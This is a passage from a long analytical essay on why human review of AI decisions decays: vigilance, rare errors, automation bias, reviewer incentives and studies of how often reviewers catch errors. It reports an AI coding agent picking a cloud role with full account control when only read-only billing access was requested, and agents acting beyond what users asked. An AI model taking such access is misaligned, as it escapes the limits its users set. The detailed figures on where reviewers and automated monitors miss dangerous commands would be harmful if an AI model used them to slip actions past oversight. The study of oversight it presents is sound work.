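| Sterz and colleagues | Ineffective, for lack of knowledge | Can be effective against systematic faults |
| ICO draft on Article 22A | Not meaningful, because the officer does not consider the relevant data | Not meaningful, because design comes too early |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Unclear | Does not replace oversight during use |
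| US "appropriate levels" wording | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting |

The officer can reject proposals with low confidence scores, which may stop some bad ones. But the lender could program the software to do the same and save the officer's time. Among proposals with the same score, the officer cannot tell good from bad, so he or she would on average reject the same share of each.

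Article 14 gives no clear answer because its list does not mention the system's input. An officer who understands the system's general limits, reads the score correctly and can override it has most of what the list requires, even without seeing any repayment histories. The article's basic requirement is effective oversight, though, and a court might decide that this falls short. EU data protection law is stricter. The *SCHUFA* ruling applies where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, as Rijo notes, and an officer who has only the score can hardly avoid doing so.

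The designer has much more influence than the officer but exercises it earlier. The ICO does not consider this meaningful involvement, because the designer cannot change the outcome for a particular person. The draft treats simple rules differently. A human has made the decision if a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its software applies that rule, but the software has made the decision if a lettings platform uses it to judge a tenant's reliability from their history. A designer's control therefore counts when the rule leaves the software nothing to evaluate.

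Whether a designer or a loan officer can better prevent harm depends on the type of error. A designer who studied the lending agent's full log could stop it guessing borrowers' sex from their names, which would correct the fault for everyone. But the designer would not notice that one borrower seemed to have missed two payments only because the bank had recorded them under the wrong account. An officer could find that mistake by checking the borrower's file.

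### When a nominal controller takes the blame

Elish argues that people with little real control over a system can end up taking the blame when it fails. The term *moral crumple zone* compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Other readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room's design had misled the operators, and managers had ignored earlier problems with the plant's filters.

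News reports also focused on the pilots after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. The stall warning stopped when the angle became extreme, and came back whenever a pilot began to correct it. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

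A loan officer who signs three hundred proposals a day could end up in the same position. If managers blame the officer for a wrongful freeze, they may leave the faulty agent unfixed. Elish does not propose removing human operators, but the argument suggests that nominal control can be worse than none, because it provides someone to blame and takes pressure off the people who could fix the system. Critics of human oversight have also warned that it can make flawed systems seem legitimate, which is one reason the scholar Ben Green wants institutions to show that oversight works before relying on it.

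A defender of nominal review can reply that even an inattentive reviewer stops some bad proposals. Removing the reviewer would not ensure that the right people were blamed, and courts and employers can assign blame more fairly while keeping the reviewer. Elish accepts that operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer, not the technicians.

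This reply works only if the reviewer's presence doesn't make everyone else much less careful. Let p₀ be the error rate without a reviewer, p₁ the error rate before review when there is one, and d the share of errors the reviewer catches. Review does more harm than good if p₁ × (1 − d) is greater than p₀. For the reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of errors, an increase of about 16 percent in the error rate is enough, while for one who catches 90 percent, the rate would have to rise more than tenfold.

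Elish's cases don't quantify this effect, but a 2018 crash in Arizona shows how it could arise. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The car was a modified Volvo, and its own automatic braking would probably have stopped it in time. But that braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, which left the safety driver as the backup. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

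## Why scrutiny decays

People who review an AI system's proposals have a job like that of Uber's safety driver, who had to watch a car that rarely needed help. Several things can make them check less than they should. Their attention may fade, or they may stop expecting errors. They may rely too heavily on the machine's answer, or lose the skill to judge it. They may also have more to lose than to gain by checking. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a rest break helps a tired loan officer but not one whose commission depends on approvals.

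### Attention fades during a long watch

*Vigilance decline* is the drop in people's ability to notice rare signals as they keep watch for longer. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasions when it jumped two steps at once. In sessions of up to two hours, they missed more of these jumps after the first half hour.

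Mackworth's signals were brief, so anyone whose attention had drifted missed them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is different because an X-ray stays in view until the expert moves on. A loan file also stays in view, so an officer whose attention drifts can reread it, and the lapse causes a miss only if they click "accept" before their attention returns. Vigilance decline therefore applies most directly to a person on the loop, who must step in at the right moment.

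Mind wandering can make people miss a target even when it stays on the screen. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for some people and 50 percent for others. The researchers followed a quarter of the searches with a question about whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more Ts when their minds had wandered. On displays with a T, the 10 percent group also reported more mind wandering. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the T often added little to their predictions of who would miss it.

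Dewis and colleagues do not attribute all the misses to mind wandering, because the margins between their competing statistical models were often small and two decades of research point to other causes. The study also did not induce the mind wandering, so a person who cared little about the task might have both daydreamed more and searched less carefully. In that case, daydreaming would not be the whole cause of the misses.

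A manager can look for vigilance decline by comparing the first hour of a shift with the last. If the share of bad proposals stays the same but reviewers catch fewer of them in the last hour, tiredness or boredom is a likely cause. If reviewers miss just as many in the first hour, something else is causing the misses.

### People miss more errors when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 7 percent to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

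If the searchers' targets are treated as AI errors, cutting the error rate p from 50 to 1 percent lowered the detection rate d from 93 to 70 percent. Better AI still helps overall, since among 10,000 items searchers would miss 350 of 5,000 targets at the higher rate and 30 of 100 at the lower rate. But targets became 50 times rarer while misses became only about 12 times rarer, so the drop in detection cancelled much of the gain.

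A leading explanation is that people shift two thresholds when targets are rare. They demand more evidence before calling something a target, and they tend to give up looking sooner. Both habits save time and usually lead to the right answer, because there is usually no target to find.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets made people much more inclined to answer "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations, but did not reliably change their ability to tell targets from other items. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable difference from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, a common sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

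The shift was also larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. This makes sense, because most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. A loan officer who learned the outcome of every proposal would mostly learn that accepting had been correct. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks shift the opposite way and gradually widen their idea of the rare category, which at an approval step would mean rejecting more good proposals.

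The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where cancers were common. They missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work. Lack of skill cannot explain the gap, because the specialists and the images were the same. The separate session differed from normal work in other ways too, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

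A reviewer who opens every document and takes as long as before may still miss more problems when problems are rare. In *No stone unturned* (2026), people searched for a T on the sides of virtual cubes, which they had to rotate. They missed more Ts when Ts were rare, even though they spent no less time on the displays without one.

Researchers have had little success in removing the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many failed attempts. The effect persisted when experimenters used eye trackers to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, filmed them as they searched, or made them wait before answering. Studies disagree on whether having two people search helps. One team eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target, whether or not there was one, but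 at an airport this method would flag something in every bag. The effect returned when another team also asked people whether the item they had picked was a target.

Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and one raised detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into the normal run of rare ones. People then caught more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Becker and colleagues got a similar benefit by scattering known targets through the task, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. But the benefit depended on which targets they planted. When people searched for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts helped them find Ts. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over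 having two people read each scan.

### The machine's answer comes first

People miss rare targets even when no machine advises them. At an approval step, they also see an answer before they have thought about the question, which exposes them to automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is trusting the machine over evidence that it is wrong. Anchoring is starting from the first answer you see, whoever gave it, and adjusting too little.

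Suppose the lending agent proposes freezing an account and puts the risk of default at 92 percent. An anchored officer might read the file, find it reassuring and settle on 80 percent, though they would have said 40 percent if they had read the file before seeing the agent's estimate. An officer with automation bias might reach 40 percent alone and then defer to the agent, assuming it must know better.

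An experimenter could separate anchoring from deference to machines by changing when officers see the agent's estimate or who they think made it. If officers write down their own estimate first, anchoring should weaken, but an officer who defers to machines may still switch to the agent's. If the experimenter attributes the same estimate to a junior colleague, deference to machines should disappear while anchoring remains.

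Mitchell and colleagues describe other shortcuts that people take with AI output. Some users treat fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. Agents also interrupt users with repeated requests for permission, and after enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

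However, many studies find *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They still put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore underrate AI and still work less because of it, so a warning not to trust AI too much would not necessarily make that reviewer read more.

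### Reviewers lose skill and lose track

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" describes what happens when a company automates the routine part of a job and leaves a person to deal with the failures. That person gets less practice at the ordinary work, and so becomes less able to handle the difficult cases that remain. Better automation makes the problem worse because it leaves the person even less practice.

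A loan officer who assessed twenty applications a day from scratch knew what a normal repayment history looked like. After two years of reading an agent's summaries, the same officer may no longer notice an unusual history. A new officer who has only ever reviewed the agent's work may never learn to spot one. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

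Skill takes months or years to fade, but a reviewer can lose *situation awareness*, their grasp of what is happening in the system they oversee, in an afternoon. An AI agent may have taken forty steps before it requests approval. To judge the next step, the reviewer needs to know the goal, the plan and how it has changed, which tools the agent has used, and what they returned. Agents produce this material faster than anyone can read it. A loan officer who knows lending well may still have no idea why an agent is requesting approval to contact a borrower's employer.

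One way to tell these problems apart is to give the reviewer a complete case with no AI involved. A reviewer who judges it badly lacks the skill. If they judge it well but fail when they join an agent's task halfway through, they have probably lost track of the task.

The evidence on AI and skill is suggestive but uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance, early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, and accounts from programmers who supervise agents, including one who called the work "stultifying". The programmers' accounts and the brain connectivity findings don't measure how many more bad proposals a reviewer will miss. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that more AI assistance can lower productivity when people's skill depends on how they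 work, but it does not estimate the size of the effect.

Sceptics expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for its user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still in progress. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust to them. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but agents are too new for anyone to know how much skill people will lose.

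### Better AI makes checking harder to pay for

Even a skilled, alert reviewer may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at e. The employer cannot see this effort, so it pays a bonus b whenever the final outcome is correct. For simplicity, suppose also that the reviewer never rejects a good proposal.

A reviewer who accepts everything unread gets a correct outcome with probability 1 − p, where p is the error rate. One who checks gets a correct outcome with probability 1 − p × (1 − d), because only the bad proposals they miss now cause errors. Checking therefore raises the chance of earning the bonus by p × d. It pays only if the extra expected bonus covers the effort:

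b × p × d ≥ e, which means b ≥ e / (p × d)

If the effort is worth $1 and a careful reviewer catches 90 percent of bad proposals, the smallest sufficient bonus is as follows.

| Error rate (p) | Bonus needed per correct outcome |
|---|---|
| 10% | $11 |
| 1% | $111 |
| 0.1% | $1,111 |

The employer would owe this bonus on almost every proposal, because almost every outcome is correct. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, an officer who reviews 300 proposals a day would earn about $333,000 a day for effort worth $300.

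The checking may still be worth doing. Suppose a wrongful freeze costs the lender $5,000. Checking 1,111 proposals takes $1,111 of effort and prevents one such freeze on average. But the bonuses needed to motivate that effort would total more than $1.2 million.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A rational company may then delay adopting the better system, let the AI work unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. It may do so even where a person and an AI working together would give the best result.

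More elaborate bonus schemes don't solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outcomes, expected pay must grow at least as fast as 1/p to sustain a given level of effort, where p is the error rate. This holds for reviewers who care only about their average earnings, and it also covers random spot checks. For any other scheme that rewards accuracy alone, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, but still without limit as p approaches zero. Employers can avoid this by planting errors and paying reviewers for the ones they catch, because the employer then controls how often there is an error to find.

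The proof assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. An employer could instead fine the reviewer $1,111 for each bad outcome. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the fine would give the same incentive, and a careful reviewer would lose only about 11 cents per proposal on average. But few employees would accept such a contract, and those who did would have a strong reason to reject anything doubtful.

People also work for reasons other than money, such as professional pride. However, money does not fully overcome the low-prevalence effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that rewarding targets unequally helped people find the rare ones, but that rarity affected their performance more than reward did. Even if an employer solved the incentive problem, reviewers would still miss rare errors.

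### Falling asleep at the wheel

An earlier model gives a similar result without a bonus scheme. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's recommendation or make the effort to find the right answer for certain. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort subtracts C, so checking yields 1 − C. The recruiter checks only when, given the AI's signal, the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C.

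Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI's signal makes the recruiter 89 percent sure, the recruiter checks and gets the answer right. With a slightly better AI, the recruiter is 91 percent sure, follows the recommendation and is wrong 9 percent of the time, so the better AI leads to worse decisions. The recruiter's choice is rational, because following the recommendation has an expected payoff of 0.91, while checking yields 0.90 after subtracting the effort, but the employer might well have preferred the check. Susan Athey and colleagues made a related argument in an earlier model. As Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* explains, giving an AI system too much authority can reduce people's motivation to look for themselves.

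Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each had about an hour to judge 44 job applications purely on the applicant's mathematical ability, for an hourly wage and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from real people whose scores in an international skills survey supplied the right answers. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or nearly all of the time, and they knew which they had. After 12 practice applications, the last 32 counted. These are the estimated results, after adjusting for recruiters' characteristics:

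| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about eleven seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, too large a difference to attribute to chance. The evidence on accuracy is much less clear, since the one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance. The group with the weaker AI did better only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, and that result was borderline.

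The table also raises Collins's question in *Human-AI collaboration* about how much harm falling asleep at the wheel actually did in this experiment. The 85 percent AI would have scored 85 percent by itself. Recruiters overrode it about a quarter of the time and scored 74 percent, so on balance their overrides did harm. The experiment is good evidence that people work less hard alongside better AI, but these recruiters would have done better by following the AI every time.

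If the recruiters had put in less effort because they were tired, the differences in accuracy between the groups should have changed as the session went on. The differences were nearly the same in the first and second halves, which fits a choice recruiters made early on to put in less effort. The session lasted an hour, which is too short to show what happens by the end of a working day.

### Quotas, blame and commissions

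Employers can make this worse. A quota of three hundred files a day discourages careful checks, because spending ten minutes on one file leaves less time for the others. Impatient colleagues discourage them too. If expecting blame for delay raises a reviewer's cost per check from $1 to $3, the bonus needed at an error rate of 1 percent rises from $111 to $333.

Reviewers are usually blamed for delays sooner than for mistakes. A branch manager with a waiting customer will complain the same afternoon, while a bad approval may not be discovered for months, and the reviewer can then point out that the system recommended it.

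Some reviewers gain from approving. Suppose a loan officer earns a commission on every new loan and no bonus for avoiding bad ones. The officer loses a commission by rejecting a bad loan, so a careful officer earns less than a careless one even if checking takes no effort. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approval and that employers drop volume targets. The first recommendation is difficult to follow with AI agents, because the person who approves an agent's actions is often the user who wants the task finished.

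Developers can add a further problem if they treat approvals as evidence of success in training. A tired reviewer approves confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Training on those approvals rewards the system for producing more of them, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from how developers train and evaluate agents, but have not measured it in practice.

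An employer can test for organisational causes by changing only the rules. If the lender drops its quota and the same officers then catch more seeded errors in the same kinds of files, neither their skill nor the AI was the main obstacle.

### When checking less makes sense

Reviewers may be right to scrutinize proposals less as AI improves. An hour spent reviewing proposals that are almost all good prevents little harm and could be put to better use. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people.

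Whether this argument holds depends on the size of the loss. If each bad outcome costs L, a check prevents an expected loss of p × d × L and is worth making only if that exceeds e. Suppose an error costs $200, the error rate is 0.1 percent and the reviewer catches 90 percent of errors. A $1 check then prevents an average loss of 18 cents. Among 10,000 proposals there would be about ten errors, costing $2,000 in total, and checking every proposal would cost $10,000 and catch about nine of them. If the errors are independent, their number will almost never exceed twenty. A lender can budget for those losses, compensate the borrowers and have its officers do more useful work.

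The argument fails for rare errors that do enormous damage. If the loss is $10 million instead of $200, the same $1 check prevents an expected loss of $9,000. But the reviewer's bonus, workload and boredom haven't changed, so the reviewer will probably skim just as much. Experience won't correct this. After 1,000 good proposals in a row, a reviewer can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 0.3 percent, which is far too high when one error costs $10 million.

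Light scrutiny can also fail when small errors arrive together. Suppose that on one day in a thousand, a faulty update makes all 300 of the agent's proposals wrong. The long-run error rate is still 0.1 percent, but the errors all reach the officer on the same day. An officer who glances at each proposal may accept them all, whereas one who reads five properly and skips the rest would almost certainly discover the fault. Reading a sample would not protect against a single disastrous proposal among thousands of good ones. To catch that one, someone has to read every proposal that could do so much damage.

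## How much human reviewers catch

Nearly all the commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but an occasional one would wipe a database. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has traditionally handled this with permission prompts, which show the user a command and wait for a yes or a no. In 2026 Anthropic published a test of how often people reject commands that they should reject.

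### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built only for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. Each tester saw exactly one of these seeded errors.

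Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6 percent with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode let through. The other figures in this table follow from those two:

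| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, so the testers added about half a percentage point. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5 percent of those it missed. The commands auto mode missed were probably less obvious, and people found them harder to catch too.

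Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, though part of the drop may have occurred because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have included more who never read them. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Fatigue is still the smaller part of the problem, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

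The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so subtler ones would presumably have fooled more of them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default for most of its subscribers.

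Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean either that one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could fix the first problem by choosing better reviewers, but fixing the second would require changing the work itself. Giving each tester several dangerous commands would have shown which explanation was right.

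Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse about 3 percent of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, a refusal early in a session was good evidence that the command was dangerous, but after fifty prompts, when they refused about 5 percent of dangerous commands, a refusal was very weak evidence.

People at work do catch some of an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version of the automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user asked. Some of these were on record only because an Anthropic employee had refused them. The check missed 17 percent, or about nine. Anthropic conceded that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards. The experiment suggests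 that such people are rare, but its participants were paid strangers. The 52 cases also don't show how many similar actions employees had approved.

### Prompts, plans and pull requests

In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many people click by reflex. The experiment is much stronger evidence of this than the approval rate, which is weak evidence on its own.

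Many users have found ways to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and some of those rules allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of commands. This difference could arise even if users review both equally carefully, because rejection rates also depend on how many proposals are bad. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90 percent of bad proposals and 1 percent of good ones, for both plans and commands. If 43 percent of plans are unsuitable and 2 percent of commands are dangerous, that reviewer's rejection rates will match the observed 39 and 3 percent.

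Users probably review plans more carefully than commands, since people who caught 90 percent of dangerous commands would not have approved 910 out of 1,053 in the experiment. This may be because a plan is in plain language and arrives before the work starts. Users also know what they wanted and will lose time if the agent builds something else. A command is often obscure, interrupts the user in the middle of another thought, and is nearly always fine.

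However, users often reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they have caught an error that matters for safety. A sound plan can also lead to a dangerous command later. In one incident inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account. A reviewer would have approved a plan to "set up billing access", but auto mode detected that the role gave more access than the employee had requested.

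Anthropic also reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Removing approval prompts may not explain all of this large increase, because Anthropic did not assign customers to auto mode at random. Teams that already rely heavily on agents have the most reason to adopt it, and they may have been increasing their output anyway. The figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much the prompts reduced output. It counts proposed changes but does not measure their quality.

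Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This comparison has similar weaknesses, because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are not typical. Still, manual approval should have had the lower rate if people had been reading the prompts closely.

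### Screening inventions with an AI's verdict in view

Whether an idea deserves funding is less clear-cut than whether a command is dangerous. People can disagree in good faith, and an AI system's opinion may sway them. A team led by Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School studied this at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for socially useful inventions.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, recruited 228 people to screen 48 entries to a competition on global health. Each had to pass or fail an entry on five criteria, some factual and some a matter of judgement. The researchers had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, judge the same entries, and it passed 20 of the 48. Screeners worked under two of three conditions, in random order. They saw no AI verdict, the verdict alone, or the verdict with a written rationale. These are the results:

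| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when the AI passed an entry | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when the AI failed an entry | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| Entries passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

In the first column, agreement means that people reached the same verdict as the AI without seeing it. The largest shift came when the AI failed an entry on a matter of judgement. People passed 76 percent of these entries on their own, 56 percent when they saw the AI's verdict, and under 45 percent when they also saw a rationale. The rationale made no clear difference on factual criteria, where a screener could check the claim against the application.

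The 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates) shifted towards the AI's rejections about as much as the 156 non-experts did. Screeners who clicked through more of the material overrode the AI more often when it failed an entry on factual grounds, particularly if they had its rationale to check. Reading more may have made them doubt the AI, or those who already doubted it may have looked for support.

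Agreeing with an AI isn't a mistake if the AI is right. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on the same experiment, assesses the quality of the 3,002 decisions. It reports that screeners did better with AI than without it, and that adding a rationale made them comply more but didn't improve their choices.

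A newer version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports worse results for the rationales. It compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. The verdict alone improved decisions, but the verdict with a rationale did not, because it led people to reject more entries that the panel would have advanced. The researchers say the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person rightly rejects the AI's advice. The two versions disagree on whether screeners with a rationale did better than screeners with no AI, but both find that adding a rationale made screeners follow the AI more often without making their decisions more accurate.

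Wright calls the 228 evaluators experienced, but 113 of them were undergraduates taking part for course credit. The screen also showed a countdown of two and a half minutes for each entry. A professional with half an hour might have checked the rationale claim by claim. In many real approval queues, though, reviewers have less than two and a half minutes per item.

### Medicine, scheduling and parole

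Other recent experiments also find that explanations do little to help people catch a machine's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI system that combined more than one kind of data. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations raised the overall odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

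A detection rate of 40 percent is almost three times that of Anthropic's testers. These participants had only the decision to make, whereas the testers were trying to get code written and the prompts interrupted them. Most approval steps at work are like the coding study, because the reviewer has other things to do.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026) tested AI-written explanations that ranged from plain to highly persuasive. The explanations made people rely on the AI somewhat more, but accuracy was about the same as with the AI's predictions alone. There were early signs that the most persuasive explanations made decisions worse.

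An experiment on hospital rosters suggests that an explanation can fail to help because people read it instead of checking the AI's work. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people deciding whether to accept an AI system's changes to a shift plan. When the screen showed an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They liked having it, but they accepted no more or fewer suggestions and felt no more confident. Three participants never noticed the explanations.

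Doctors may be open to the same effect. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and members of the public judged skin images with help from an AI system. In some situations, adding explanations to the system's recommendations did more harm than good.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a simulated parole board. Participants received deliberately biased recommendations along with explanations about their fairness, and the explanations made the joint human-AI decisions fairer. These explanations showed where a recommendation may be unfair, which gives a reviewer something definite to correct, whereas rationales like MIT Solve's justify the AI's conclusion. The researchers wrote both the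 recommendations and the explanations to control how much bias each contained, and they acknowledge that a real AI system might be more persuasive. A real system would also have to detect its own bias before anyone could explain it.

Reviewers need to override AI when it is wrong, rather than simply override it more often. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode a fairly accurate system about a quarter of the time and made their decisions worse. So far, explanations of the AI's output have rarely helped reviewers recognize when to disagree.

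### Employers who thought they were reviewing

Outside the laboratory, organisations often believe they have human review when they don't. In March 2026 the ICO published what it had learned from employers that use automated tools to sort job applicants. These tools typically score each applicant's written answers and tests for fit with the role. Most of the employers said the tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose whom to take forward.

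The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that many decisions about applicants were in practice solely automated. Managers who faced large numbers of applications concentrated on the high scorers and often did not look at the scores or answers of the rest. In the ICO's case study, a tool grades applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO says the law treats the red applicants as rejected by the software, even though the manager clicked the button.

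A manager reviewing a hiring tool's recommendations can check some carefully and rubber-stamp the rest. Suppose the tool marks 200 applicants green and 500 red, and gets 5 percent of each group wrong. The manager reads the green applications closely and removes most of the ten unsuitable applicants, but accepts every red rating and so rejects 25 good applicants. An employer who checked the manager's work on the shortlist would be impressed, but would never discover the other mistakes, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

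The employers had a reasonable case. Their managers could open any application, had instructions to review all the scores, and made the final selection by hand. People had also helped design the scoring and choose what it rewarded. The ICO replied, as it usually does, that design comes too early to count. An employer might add that recruiters with a thousand paper applications have always skimmed the weak ones, but those recruiters looked at the CVs themselves and could notice something odd that a score leaves out.

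The regulator said employers can continue if they either have someone properly consider every applicant or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the Article 22C safeguards. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 percent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

The ICO's findings concern a legal category and include no detection rate. The regulator does not say how many good applicants the managers missed, how long they spent on each, or what share of the employers fell short. Its evidence shows that many low scorers got no real review, but the ICO did not investigate whether they deserved better.

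### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to decide whether to pay for certain routine tests. The system checked whether the test and the patient's diagnosis were paired on a list that Cigna drew up. If they were, it approved the claim. If not, it marked the claim for refusal on the ground that the test was not medically necessary, and one of Cigna's doctors signed the refusal.

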